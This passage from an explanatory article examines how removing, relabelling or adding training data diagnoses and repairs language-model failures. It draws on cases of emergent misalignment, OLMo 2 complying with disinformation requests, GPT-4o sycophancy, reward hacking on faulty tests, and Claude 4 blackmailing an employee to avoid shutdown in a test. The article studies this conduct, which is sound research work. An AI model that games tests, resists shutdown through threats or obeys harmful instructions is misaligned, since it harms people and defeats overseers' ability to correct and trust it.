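Removing only group A and removing only group B reduce the rate of the mistake by a combined total of about 9 points, but removing both groups eliminates it. An investigator who trained twelve models without group A would have a 57% chance of seeing all twelve make the mistake, and might conclude that A did not contribute to it, then use the same test to conclude the same about B.

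Influence scores have the same weakness. *Simfluence* (2023) points out that a hundred examples that teach the same essential thing could all rank below one that teaches something unique but less important.

*Most Influential Subset Selection* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) derives an exact formula for the effect of removing duplicates in linear regression, which fits a straight line or its equivalent in more dimensions. If the data contain c copies of an example, removing all of them changes a prediction by c(1 − h)/(1 − ch) times as much as removing one. Here h, the leverage, measures how strongly one copy pulls the fitted line towards itself. With two copies and a leverage of 0.4, removing both has six times the effect of removing one. Effects can also cancel, so two removals that each raise a prediction may raise it less together than one of them does alone.

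Testing the removal of every combination of suspect groups soon becomes impractical, since ten groups have 1,023 combinations. Hu and colleagues instead recommend removing the top-ranked example, recalculating the scores for the rest, and repeating. This captures some of the interactions that a single ranking misses. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) reports that choosing the digit images with the best individual scores, ignoring interactions, produced worse models than choosing images at random.

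Another approach is to remove many random subsets and estimate each example's effect from the results. In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) trained 300,000 small image classifiers, each on a random half of 50,000 photographs. For each test image, they gave every training image a weight, and they predicted how a classifier would do on that test image by adding up the weights of the images in its training half. On new random halves, the correlation between predicted and average actual results was above 0.99. Effects can therefore be nearly additive when the removals are random, even though they are far from additive in the example with groups A and B.

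Ilyas and colleagues also used the weights to choose which training images to remove. For about half of the test images, removing fewer than 200 training images (0.4% of the data) made the classifier misclassify the test image. Mislabelling 35 had the same effect. A prediction can therefore depend on a small group of training images that random removal would almost never eliminate, and mislabelling images in that group can affect the prediction more than removing them.

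### Emergent misalignment

Researchers have used ablation most extensively to study emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad answers makes a model misbehave in many unrelated situations. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 after fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice.

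*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) found the same effect in models trained on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. When a user asked for ten ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice listed robbing a bank first. Fine-tuning on correct answers in the same subjects did not have this effect, so neither the subject matter nor fine-tuning in general was responsible.

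The researchers also varied the proportion of bad answers while keeping the dataset at 6,000 examples. Broad misbehaviour appeared once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. These thresholds depend on the test, though. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. With 20% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions. The rate was 22.3% when the prompt also told it to format its answers as a Python string, a format that resembled the insecure examples.

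In another experiment, a fifth of the training data was fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest was normal recipes for other dishes. The model behaved well when a user was bored on a road trip, but gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip. An investigator who removed most of the bad data and then asked only standard questions could wrongly conclude that the failure was gone. Tests after an ablation should therefore include prompts that resemble the removed data.

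### Which bad advice mattered most

Most of these studies treat all bad examples alike. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, asked whether some contribute more than others. They trained on 5,900 of the 6,000 examples in each of three datasets from Wang and colleagues, which contain bad advice on cars, careers and education. They ranked the examples by estimated influence on misaligned answers, removed part of the data and retrained. They ran each condition twelve times, combining four sets of starting parameters with three orderings of the data.

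To measure misalignment, they asked each model 44 questions, ten times each, and had another model score the answers from 0 to 9. They counted answers scoring below 3 as misaligned. The table gives the approximate results for OLMo 3 7B after training on career advice. WildGuard is a separate classifier that rates how harmful a text is.

| Fifth of the data removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
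| None | 45% |
| Random | Almost unchanged |
| Most influential | 40% |
| Least influential | Almost 55% |
| Most harmful according to WildGuard | No significant change |
| Least harmful according to WildGuard | 47% |

The random removals rule out the amount of data as the explanation. Repeating some of the remaining examples to keep the number of training steps constant also made almost no difference. The researchers computed the influence scores from answers to the same questions they used to measure misalignment. This could have favoured the method, but scores based on half of the questions worked just as well.

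Redundancy probably explains much of why removing the most influential fifth of the data caused only a drop from 45% to 40%. Training on a random 5% of the examples produced slightly more misalignment than training on all of them, so the remaining 80% was sixteen times as much data as was needed to produce the misalignment. Removing a group of examples tests whether a failure depends on that group. Training on the group alone tests whether it is enough to cause the failure, and here many different groups were.

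The choice of examples still mattered. Models trained on the most influential 5% gave misaligned answers up to 60% of the time, compared with about 20% for a different selection of the same size. When the researchers repeated examples to keep the length of training the same, even the top 1% reproduced most of the effect, while the bottom 1% barely raised misalignment.

It is harder to explain why removing the least influential fifth of the examples made the model worse, since they were also bad advice. One possibility is that milder examples weaken the effect of the extreme ones. One of the most influential examples advised a digital strategist to avoid all courses and post on social media at random. One of the least influential recommended a beginners' course to an engineer with 14 years' experience, which is unhelpful but hardly malicious.

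Part of the difference comes from how well the models learned the narrow task. A model trained on only the least influential fifth of the data gave bad career advice slightly less than 80% of the time, compared with about 95% for a model trained on the full dataset. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that broad misbehaviour increases as a model learns the narrow data better.

All eleven models that Paulo and colleagues tested became misaligned, but they differed in which examples mattered most. Influence rankings calculated for the same model with different seeds had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85. Between models, the correlation was mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for car advice and sometimes negative for career and education advice. Removing data from OLMo's training set according to another model's ranking generally had less effect than using OLMo's own.

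### Dependence on data and the reason for a failure

Paulo and colleagues could not explain why some examples had more influence than others. The most influential examples tended to be more clearly wrong and more overconfident, but the correlations were only moderate, and selecting data by these traits had less effect than selecting it by influence.

A successful ablation also doesn't show whether the labels were wrong. Sycophancy is misgeneralization if the model learned it from the correctly labelled conversations about greatest common divisors, and a learned label error if the model learned it from mislabelled ones. Removing the conversations responsible should prevent it in either case.

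Paulo and colleagues also trained models on an equal mixture of good and bad advice. WildGuard separated the good advice from the bad almost perfectly, and did so better than influence scores. Yet removing the most influential fifth of the examples reduced misalignment slightly more than removing the fifth that WildGuard rated most harmful, even though WildGuard's selection contained more bad advice. Finding wrong labels is therefore different from finding the examples that a failure most depends on.

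To test the labels, an investigator can keep the questions and correct the answers. Wang and colleagues' comparison of good and bad advice comes close to this. The new answers should differ from the old ones only in correctness, which is difficult to achieve. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a misaligned Qwen model on safe financial advice. The model seemed to recover after only 40 examples and to resist further training on risky advice. However, the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared and risky advice could misalign the model again.

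Format can matter as much as length. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) rewrote bad medical advice as code and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same. Misalignment fell by an average of 52.5% across the models and datasets they tested. An investigator who replaced bad advice with correct code might therefore credit the correct labels with an improvement that came partly from the change in format.

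Correct labels may not prevent the problem either. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on either the highest-voted or the lowest-voted answers to chemistry questions from a public forum. Both datasets produced broad misalignment, though the lowest-voted answers produced more. Votes are an imperfect measure of correctness, and any further fine-tuning can weaken a model's earlier safety training, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of labels.

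Researchers can agree that the bad examples caused the failure and still disagree about why the model generalized as it did. Wang and colleagues argue that a model learns many characters, or "personas", in pretraining, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the malicious ones. They found a feature in GPT-4o's internal activity that corresponds to a toxic character. Strengthening this feature made the original model produce misaligned responses, and suppressing it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

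Li and colleagues used the original model's internal activity to measure how far each of 822 user prompts was from the training data. After fine-tuning, the closer prompts drew more harmful answers, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. That figure comes from the layer with the strongest correlation, but the pattern held across many layers. They found no such trend in a model instructed to play an evil character, and they reject the idea that the fine-tuned model switches to an evil persona. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) similarly finds that misalignment spreads more to prompts that share a task with the training data than to those that share its subject.

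These findings don't rule out personas altogether. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that a model can learn a persona that appears only in certain contexts, which would fit both the toxic feature and the effect of distance. Removing the bad advice and retraining again would not settle the dispute, because the misbehaviour would disappear under either explanation.

### Cost, and what smaller runs can show

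Retraining is practical when the suspect data come from a short fine-tuning stage, because the investigator can repeat that stage from the same starting model. Testing pretraining data takes much more computing. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters to find out whether text about AI makes models misbehave. Each run took about 20,000 H100 hours. At that rate, twelve runs with all the data, twelve without the suspect data and twelve without a random sample would take about 720,000 hours.

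Their filter flagged 9.3% of the pretraining text, which they replaced with repeats of other documents to keep the total constant. On questions that offered a choice between an aligned and a misaligned action, the share of misaligned choices fell from 45% to 31%, and on a second set from 40% to 22%. The differences are large, but the reported errors cover variation between prompt formats, not between training runs. None of the four main models was trained with a random 9% of its data removed.

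The filter removed general discussion of AI as well as stories about dangerous machines, so the result doesn't show which of these mattered. When the researchers added invented documents about misbehaving AI, misaligned choices rose from 45% to 51% on the questions those documents were based on and stayed at 40% on the others. This is only limited evidence that negative portrayals in particular were responsible.

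Using smaller models can reduce the computing such experiments need. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) trained models of different sizes on ten datasets. Changing the dataset generally affected the smaller models' losses in much the same way as the largest model's, even when the smaller models used 175 times less computing. This sometimes held even when a small model's answers were no better than guesses, because its loss still responded to the data. At 370 times less computing, the match was weaker on two of the six tests.

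In DataDecide, Magnusson and colleagues tested training datasets, including some from which they had removed sources such as Reddit posts or computer code. They correctly predicted which of two datasets would produce the better billion-parameter model about 80% of the time by comparing 150-million-parameter models trained on each. That is well above the 50% expected from guessing, but an investigator relying on the small models would still be wrong about one time in five.

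Training settings can also reverse the result of a small experiment. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared a dataset with a version that had fewer duplicates. A small increase in the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step, changed which dataset looked better. When they trained the small models with a very small learning rate, the resulting rankings of 23 datasets had a correlation above 0.95 with those from larger, carefully tuned models.

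These studies measured general performance, so their conclusions may not apply to a specific failure. The differences that Paulo and colleagues found between models suggest that small runs are more useful for identifying a harmful source than for picking out the worst examples within it. A small model may also be too weak to learn the mistake, like the crude spam filter that couldn't tell foreign invoices from others. If the failure doesn't appear when the small model trains on all the data, retraining that model with some data removed can't reveal the cause.

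## Repairing the data behind a known failure

Targeted data cleaning means removing, relabelling or adding data to repair one known failure. Like an ablation, it involves changing the data and retraining, but its purpose is to fix the failure rather than to test an explanation for it. A repair can work for reasons unrelated to the original cause.

### A safety failure in OLMo 2

One of the best-documented repairs concerns OLMo 2, an earlier generation of the open models from the nonprofit research institute Ai2. Ai2 trained it by DPO on 378,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and released versions from just before and just after this stage. Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri compared the two versions of the 7-billion-parameter model in *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), a paper from Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models.

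When asked to write a message spreading false information about a competitor, both versions always refused. When "(no more than 50 words)" was added to the request, the earlier version still refused, but the later one complied in 95 of 100 attempts. The researchers found the same pattern across 120 similar prompts from a collection of real chatbot conversations, and a stronger one in the 32-billion-parameter model. A word limit doesn't make a request less harmful, and the later version still refused the request without one, so missing capability doesn't explain the failure.

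### Matching the change to training pairs

To find the pairs responsible, Xiao and Aranguri compared the change in the model's behaviour with what each pair would teach. The method has four steps:

1. **Collect examples of the failure.** Another model, Grok 4, wrote 8,000 harmful requests. The researchers kept the 150 that made only the later version comply, and only when they added an instruction about length or style.
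2. **Describe the change.** They fed both versions' answers to the earlier version and recorded its average internal activity for each. They subtracted the activity for the refusal from the activity for the harmful answer, then averaged the results over the 150 requests. This gives a direction, b.
3. **Describe each training pair.** The same subtraction, preferred answer minus rejected answer, gives a direction d for each pair.
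4. **Rank the pairs** by how closely the two directions match:

similarity = (b · d) / (|b| × |d|)

A score of 1 means the directions are the same, 0 means they are unrelated and −1 means they are opposite. The highest score was 0.59 and the lowest was −0.63.

The researchers also tested b by adding it to the earlier version's internal activity. That version then complied with many more harmful requests that included a writing instruction, but hardly any more of those without one. So b captured this particular failure rather than a general willingness to cause harm. Kowal and colleagues show that related shortcuts approximate their concept influence scores and work well when the training data and the test prompts come from similar domains.

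### Three repairs and their side effects

Xiao and Aranguri then changed the data in three ways and repeated the preference training from the earlier version each time.

| Change to the data | Reduction in harmful answers | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% | Slightly more refusals of harmless requests |
| Swap the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs | 78% | The same, and slightly worse grade-school maths |
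| Drop every pair with an answer from any of four source models | 84% | No significant change in maths |

The researchers compared their ranking with random removal and two alternatives. For the first alternative, GPT-5-mini scored the toxicity of every answer, and the researchers ranked pairs by how much more toxic the preferred answer was than the other. The second was LESS, a gradient-based method related to influence functions. Their own ranking reduced the behaviour most when they removed 30,000 pairs, but both alternatives did better when they removed only 3,000.

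The new method was also cheaper to run, at about $30, compared with $320 for LESS and $500 for GPT-5-mini. These figures leave out the cost of finding the 150 examples. To find them, the researchers generated 100 answers to each of 8,000 requests, with and without the added instruction, from both versions of the model. GPT-5-mini had to score all 3.2 million answers, about four times as many as the toxicity ranking needed. LESS used the same 150 examples, but the toxicity ranking needed none of them, so it may be the cheapest choice for a newly noticed failure.

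The three repairs test different things. Removing pairs, like any ablation, tests only whether the failure depends on them. Swapping changes only the labels and keeps the texts, but it is not a clean test of whether the labels were wrong. If each pair pushes the model a little towards compliance, removing it cancels that push, while swapping its labels also adds a push in the opposite direction. Swapping should therefore reduce harmful answers more than removal does, even if every original label was correct, so the rise from 63% to 78% is weak evidence of mislabelling.

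The third repair tests whether it matters which models wrote the answers. Twenty models had written them, GPT-4o had graded them, and the highest-scoring answer to each prompt became the preferred one. Xiao and Aranguri dropped the four models whose preferred answers appeared most often near the top of the ranking. Each ranking method gave a different set of four, so the result doesn't show which four models were responsible. This repair also removes much more data than the first, about 37% of the pairs if all twenty models contributed equally, compared with 8%.

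### Wrong labels, a wrong rule, or both

Xiao and Aranguri suggest that the data contain systematically mislabelled pairs, because in many of the top-ranked pairs the preferred answer complies with a harmful request and the rejected answer refuses. However, the direction b used in their method runs from refusal to compliance, so pairs that prefer compliance will rank highly whether or not they caused the failure. The retraining results are better evidence because they show that the failure partly depends on these pairs.

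The content of the top-ranked pairs also complicates the diagnosis. In four of the top five, the prompt was for crude comedy or sexual fiction, and in the fifth it was for a poem mocking a public figure's appearance. None of these prompts resembled a request to spread false information about a competitor. Whether it is wrong to prefer the crude story over a refusal depends on Ai2's policy on fiction. Some of the lowest-ranked pairs look at least as doubtful, including one in which the preferred answer declined to write a sarcastic critique of a children's television show.

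Even if all the labels on crude fiction were mistakes, a model that learned only those mistakes would write crude fiction. To produce disinformation as well, it would have to generalize from them. A plausible explanation is that the dataset contained conflicting examples, with the preferred response complying with dubious requests in some and refusing in others, and that the model used detailed writing instructions as a proxy for when to comply. Many top-ranked prompts did contain such instructions. But when the researchers had GPT-5-mini consider instruction-following as well as toxicity, removing the pairs it ranked highest worked no better than before, which counts somewhat against this explanation.

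The failure therefore probably involves both questionable labels and misgeneralization, in unknown proportions. To separate them, developers could have people check the top-ranked pairs against a written policy, then retrain two models, one with only the wrong labels corrected and the other with only the correctly labelled fiction removed. If the second model also stopped writing disinformation, wrong labels could not be the whole explanation.

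### Predicting failures before training

Xiao and Aranguri needed a model that had already failed. A later Goodfire method, which the company calls predictive data debugging, is meant to find problems in the data before preference training. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) applied it to Dolci, the dataset of about 260,000 preference pairs that Ai2 used for OLMo 3.

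They ran the answers through an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, extracted features with a sparse autoencoder, and grouped the features that tend to occur together. They also sorted the answer pairs by topic. Within each topic, they measured how much more often each group of features appeared in preferred answers than in rejected ones, then subtracted the average difference in the rest of the data.

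If 10% of preferred answers and 60% of rejected answers on a topic contain a refusal, the difference is −50 points. If the difference in the rest of the dataset is −5 points, the topic's score is −45, which predicts that training will make refusals rarer on that topic. Subtracting the difference in the rest of the dataset corrects for dataset-wide patterns. For example, preferred answers may be longer throughout and so contain more of every feature.

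The researchers then trained the model and compared its answers with the predictions. The predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation in how much the groups of features changed (R² = 0.9). They were less accurate in a second analysis of particular kinds of prompt (R² = 0.58), perhaps because many of these kinds made up only about 0.1% of the data. Both tests used prompts from Dolci itself, so the method might predict behaviour on unfamiliar prompts less accurately.

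The analysis showed that training on Dolci made models comply with some dangerous requests, and safety benchmarks confirmed that the trained model was easier to misuse. According to Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, the examples that caused this often presented the request as fiction. The method also revealed problems that few people would think to test for, such as the trained model flattering users who asked nonsensical physics questions and eagerly writing stories about characters whose flatulence kills the fish in a pond.

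Bhalla and colleagues tried several repairs. The most reliable for restoring refusals was reward shaping, which leaves the data alone and changes the reward:

new reward = old reward − λ × strength of the unwanted concept in the answer

The factor λ sets the strength of the correction. Across four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, this method was the most consistent at increasing refusals of harmful requests without increasing refusals of harmless ones, and it kept much of the improvement in general ability.

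Other repairs were less successful. The researchers tried to reduce invented web links, flattery about physics, questionable fan fiction and the ability to recognize benchmark questions. All four decreased on average, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically reliable. Preference training still made questionable fan fiction more common after the researchers removed it from the preference data. They later found many more similar examples in the data for the earlier fine-tuning stage. Preference training may have amplified a behaviour the model already had, in which case the pairs they removed were only part of the cause.

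Ai2 (2026) describes the safety result cautiously, as tracing "part of the regression" to preferred answers that complied with harmful requests.

### When removing data changes nothing

A failed repair is hard to interpret too. Rosser and Lee fine-tuned OLMo 3 on 25,000 examples and chose seven behaviours that became more common, such as using bold text, presenting both sides of an issue and telling users that their feelings are valid. They ranked the examples with several methods, including EK-FAC and a language-model judge, removed the top 10% or 25%, and retrained. For most behaviours, this worked no better than removing examples at random.

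Fewer than 0.2% of the training examples contained both "valid" and a word like "feelings", yet removing 10% of the data didn't reduce the model's use of the phrase. Removing every bold marker from the training data didn't reduce bold text either. Even training on programming problems alone produced most of the behaviours. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model learned them in an earlier training stage, as part of a general assistant persona, and that almost any assistant-style training brings them out.

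The ranking methods themselves were not useless. When the researchers mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations, the model gave misaligned answers 18.7% of the time. Removing the half of the data that each method ranked highest gave these results:

| Ranking method | Misaligned answers after removal |
|---|---|
| Random | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 12.2% |
| Comparing internal activity | 6.1% |
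| A classifier trained on internal activity | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 0% |

The judge did best in this study, but Xiao and Aranguri's judge did worse than their own method on the largest removals, so neither study shows which method is best in general. The financial advice was also much easier to recognize than the data behind a habit like presenting both sides.

Refusal was the exception among the seven behaviours. Removing the top-ranked examples reduced it, and a model trained only on programming problems didn't learn it. When the researchers added the top-ranked examples to the programming problems, the model learned to refuse. Removing and restoring the same data gives much stronger evidence of a cause than removal alone.

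Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* discusses seven possible reasons why filtering fine-tuning data often works poorly, using traits of Gemini such as negative emotion and confusion about dates. A developer who filters the suspect data and sees no change should consider whether the cause lies in an earlier training stage or is spread more widely through the data before ruling out the data.

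### Repairs in commercial models

Companies that repair a released model usually need to act quickly, and they often change several things at once. After releasing a sycophantic GPT-4o update in April 2025, for example, OpenAI reduced much of the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. It began withdrawing the update the next day.

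OpenAI's explanation also changed. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Three days later, it suggested that several changes, including the use of newer data and of ChatGPT's memory of users, had combined to cause the problem. Neither the withdrawal nor the new instructions could show which explanation was correct, and the instructions counteracted the flattery without removing its source.

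OpenAI investigated a later, less serious problem more thoroughly. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175%, mostly in metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces this to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. Nerdy responses therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses.

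The prompt for the Nerdy personality asked for playful language, which could have explained the creature words without any fault in training. To check, OpenAI compared answers to the same task with and without these words. The reward for the Nerdy personality tended to favour the answers with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets checked. OpenAI had applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but during training, mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it. OpenAI also found many mentions of goblins in the data it used to fine-tune GPT-5.5, and believes that reusing models' own answers as training data reinforced the pattern.

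This is good evidence for two causes acting together. The reward favoured an irrelevant feature, which is systematic label error, and the model then used that feature where nobody had rewarded it, which is misgeneralization. Bhalla and colleagues showed in a different model that such a habit can spread to unrelated prompts. They added mentions of goblins to the answers for 5% of the prompts in their fine-tuning and preference data, and the model then mentioned goblins in about half of its answers to unrelated test questions.

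OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking then mentioned goblins less often. Retiring a prompt doesn't change what a model has learned, so the drop shows only that the prompt had been bringing out the habit. GPT-5.5 never had the personality, yet it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, because OpenAI had started training it before finding the cause. For later training, OpenAI removed the reward and filtered out examples with creature words. In Codex, its programming tool, it instructed GPT-5.5 to avoid those words.

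The third case involved missing data. In tests before Claude Opus 4's release in May 2025, early versions of the model often obeyed harmful system prompts. One version, told to act as a shopping assistant for illegal markets, searched for weapons-grade nuclear material. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) explains that the company had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts.

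Anthropic did not think the missing dataset was the only cause of this failure, although it looks like a typical coverage gap. After several kinds of changes to training, which Anthropic needed to fix the problem, the final model very rarely behaved this way. Because these changes were combined, the result doesn't show how much the missing dataset mattered. Training an otherwise identical early version with that dataset included would have been a more direct test.

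### Why a working repair doesn't prove the cause

Adding something can fix a failure even if the lack of it didn't cause the failure, as another problem with Claude Opus 4 shows. An early version sometimes referred to Jones Foods, a fictional chicken company from an Anthropic experiment, as if the company had really been involved in its training. Anthropic believes this happened because the pretraining data included about 150,000 published transcripts of the experiment without the instructions that explained the fictional setting.

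To fix this, Anthropic left the transcripts in and trained the model to respond to prompts from the experiment as an older model, which had never seen the transcripts, would have. This removed most of the behaviour. The harmful data that was still there is a more likely cause of the behaviour than a lack of good answers to these prompts, but someone who knew only about the repair might conclude the opposite. The best evidence is the distinctive content of the errors, because a model is unlikely to invent Jones Foods independently.

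Reward shaping can mislead in the same way, because a strong enough push towards refusal will produce refusals whatever made them rare. Bhalla and colleagues could increase λ until the correction was stronger than the signal in the data, and they used the same method to make a model more playful.

A successful repair supports a diagnosis only to the extent that the repair was less likely to work if the diagnosis was wrong. Suppose an investigator thinks there is an even chance that bad preference labels caused a model to stop refusing. Adding thousands of new refusal examples would probably help in either case, perhaps 95% of the time if the labels were responsible and 90% if they were not, so success would raise the probability of the diagnosis only from 50% to 51%. Removing the suspect pairs might beat removing random pairs 70% of the time if the labels were responsible but only 10% if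 they were not, so success would raise the probability to 88%.

A failed repair also needs careful interpretation, because new data may not undo what earlier data taught. Anthropic later found that demonstrations of good behaviour were often not enough.

Repairs therefore often reveal most about causes when they change only the suspected cause. These narrow repairs may be worse for users, who benefit from having every plausible fix applied at once. A developer can release the broad repair and test the narrow one separately. For GPT-4o, the narrow test would mean training two more versions, one with every part of the April update except the reward based on users' clicks, and one with that reward as the only change.

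## Failures that remain when every label is correct

Correcting labels can fix a failure only if wrong labels helped cause it. A model can also learn to misbehave from examples whose answers are all correct, either because it learns something from them besides the answers or because they leave out the situations where the model fails.

### Honest answers that teach cheating

Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, tried to make a model cheat more without training it on a single successful cheat. They used programming problems that came with a few tests, one of them wrong. In one problem, a test expected 20 as the smallest of the numbers 10, 20 and 0. Code can pass a test like this only by treating that input as a special case, which the researchers called a hack. They proceeded in three steps:

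1. They told GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to pass the tests even if that required special cases. It hacked 28% of the time.
2. They drew ten solutions to each problem and kept an honest one, if there was one. This left 146 examples.
3. They trained GPT-4o-mini on these examples without the instruction.

On new problems of the same kind, the trained model hacked significantly more often than the original. When the researchers trained it on the honest solutions with the instruction still in place, hacking fell.

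The likely cause is the reasoning the model wrote before its code. The model mentioned the tests in half of the examples, said it intended to pass them in 32%, and pointed out that one was wrong in 20%. In the problem about the smallest number, it considered working around the faulty test before it wrote correct code. Such thoughts are a response to the instruction when it is present, but when it is absent, the model learns to think about gaming the tests without anyone suggesting it.

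The effect varied between models. When the researchers trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's solutions, hacking rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked a lot to begin with. One reader of the post suggested that the training has two opposite effects, making a model consider hacking more often but go through with it less often:

hack rate = share of problems where the model considers hacking × share of those where it goes ahead

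Suppose training raises the first share to at least 50% and cuts the second to 30%. One model would rise from 10% × 50% = 5% to 50% × 30% = 15%, while another would fall from 90% × 60% = 54% to 90% × 30% = 27%. These figures are invented, but they fit both the pattern and the finding that every model hacked more after training without the instruction than after training with it.

### Objections to the experiment

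Some hacks may have slipped past the language model that filtered the solutions. Azarbal and colleagues replied that they had checked many of the 146 examples by hand, and found and removed two or three hacks that the filter missed. Even that few could have mattered, since three in 146 is about 2%, and *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that hacks in 1.2% of fine-tuning examples strongly affected what models learned in later reinforcement learning. A better reply is that the effect also appeared in a multiple-choice version, where the model picked either an honest solution or a hacked one and no filter had to judge the code.

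Another possibility is subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output seems unrelated to it. Earlier research had found this mainly between models built on the same base model, so Azarbal and colleagues took the results in other models as evidence that the content of the reasoning mattered. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) weakens that argument a little with evidence that subliminal learning can also cross between model families, though much more weakly. A Qwen model prompted to love cats wrote lists of numbers. After training on these lists, a Llama model named cats in a few percent of its answers, up from none in 1,000, while a Qwen model trained on them did so in 57% to 80%.

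The experiment's main weakness is that it did not include a model trained on the code alone. If hacking had still risen without the reasoning, the reasoning could not have been the whole explanation. Several readers asked for this control, and Azarbal agreed that it would be very informative.

The closest match is an experiment by Dixit (2026), in *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*. Dixit fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on about 1,000 invented records of an AI agent using software tools. The records listed actions and their results, but no reasoning. In one set, the agent sometimes did something harmful, such as slowing down another program. The table shows how often the trained models leaked confidential information in a separate test.

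| Training data | Leaked information |
|---|---|
| None | 4.6% |
| A public tool-use dataset | 7.3% |
| Records written as harmless from the start | 15.5% |
| Records with harmful actions | 24.9% |
| The same records with the harmful actions removed | 24.6% |

Removing the harmful actions made almost no difference, so data can pass on an unwanted tendency without any written reasoning. But more than half of the increase also appeared with records that were harmless from the start, and deleting steps may have left unusual sequences. Each test also used only one prompt. Still, the result makes it risky to assume that training on code alone would have removed the effect Azarbal and colleagues found.

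### Whether the labels were really correct

The "perfect labels" in the title are perfect only in that the researchers selected code without special cases. Such code can still be wrong. Of the ten randomly picked examples they published, one contains an honest mistake. It should count the swaps needed to sort a list of zeros and ones, but for the list "1, 0" it returns zero instead of one.

More importantly, this kind of fine-tuning trains a model to imitate every word of an example, including the reasoning. A critic could therefore say that the examples whose reasoning expressed an intention to pass the tests were mislabeled after all, and that the experiment shows the effect of systematic label error in the reasoning, which nobody graded.

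Either way, the experiment shows that failures on familiar problems are not a reliable sign of wrong labels. The model failed on such problems, yet an auditor who checked only the final answers would have found no hacks. Auditors should also read the reasoning and find out what instructions the model had when it produced the examples.

Automatic grading may reward bad methods in the same way. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures that models learn to guess and check answers instead of deriving them, because training rewards any correct final answer. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for one bad motive, the pursuit of reward itself. The test gives a model contrasting beliefs.

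In ordinary reinforcement learning, though, accurate labels can be enough. *Steering RL Training* reports that using an error-free detector to penalize or discard every hack prevented hacking without harming performance. Azarbal and colleagues think their mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models hack today.

### Anthropic's explanation for blackmail

A better-documented failure in Claude involved no known label errors. In 2025, Anthropic tested models from several companies in fictional dilemmas. In one, an AI agent reads emails and learns that an employee about to shut it down is having an affair. Claude 4 models sometimes threatened to expose the affair unless the employee called off the shutdown.

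Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three explanations:

- **Misdirected safety training:** training meant to make Claude behave well had accidentally encouraged blackmail.
- **Bad generalization from other training:** Claude had learned the behaviour from training meant to improve its abilities.
- **A gap in safety training:** Claude had not learned how to act in such situations, so it fell back on habits from pretraining.

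The researchers concluded that Claude 4 behaved as it did in the blackmail test largely because nearly all of its safety training had consisted of conversations without tools, while the test had it act through tools. They suspect that Claude treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs often do in science fiction. Tice and colleagues cite separate research in which models resisted further training and reverted to tendencies from pretraining.

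Several results support this explanation. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research much more often when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude, as if its safety training applied mainly to a character called Claude. Training on 14 million tokens of fiction about well-behaved AIs also reduced misbehaviour, even though the stories were not about blackmail and the later training was unchanged.

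The most direct evidence comes from changing the safety training. The researchers added descriptions of tools and more varied system prompts to existing conversations, but left the users' requests alone. The tools were no use for these requests, yet misbehaviour in the dilemmas fell faster than with the original conversations. This suggests that the kind of situation in the training data mattered as well as what users asked for.

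The evidence against misdirected safety training is stronger than the evidence against the other remaining explanation, bad generalization from other training. Kutasov and colleagues found that reinforcement learning made models behave better, including a baseline model without any of the new safety data. But these runs used only tasks meant to teach harmlessness, so they provide little evidence about the effects of other training. If programming tasks had caused the blackmail, leaving them out would have hidden the problem.

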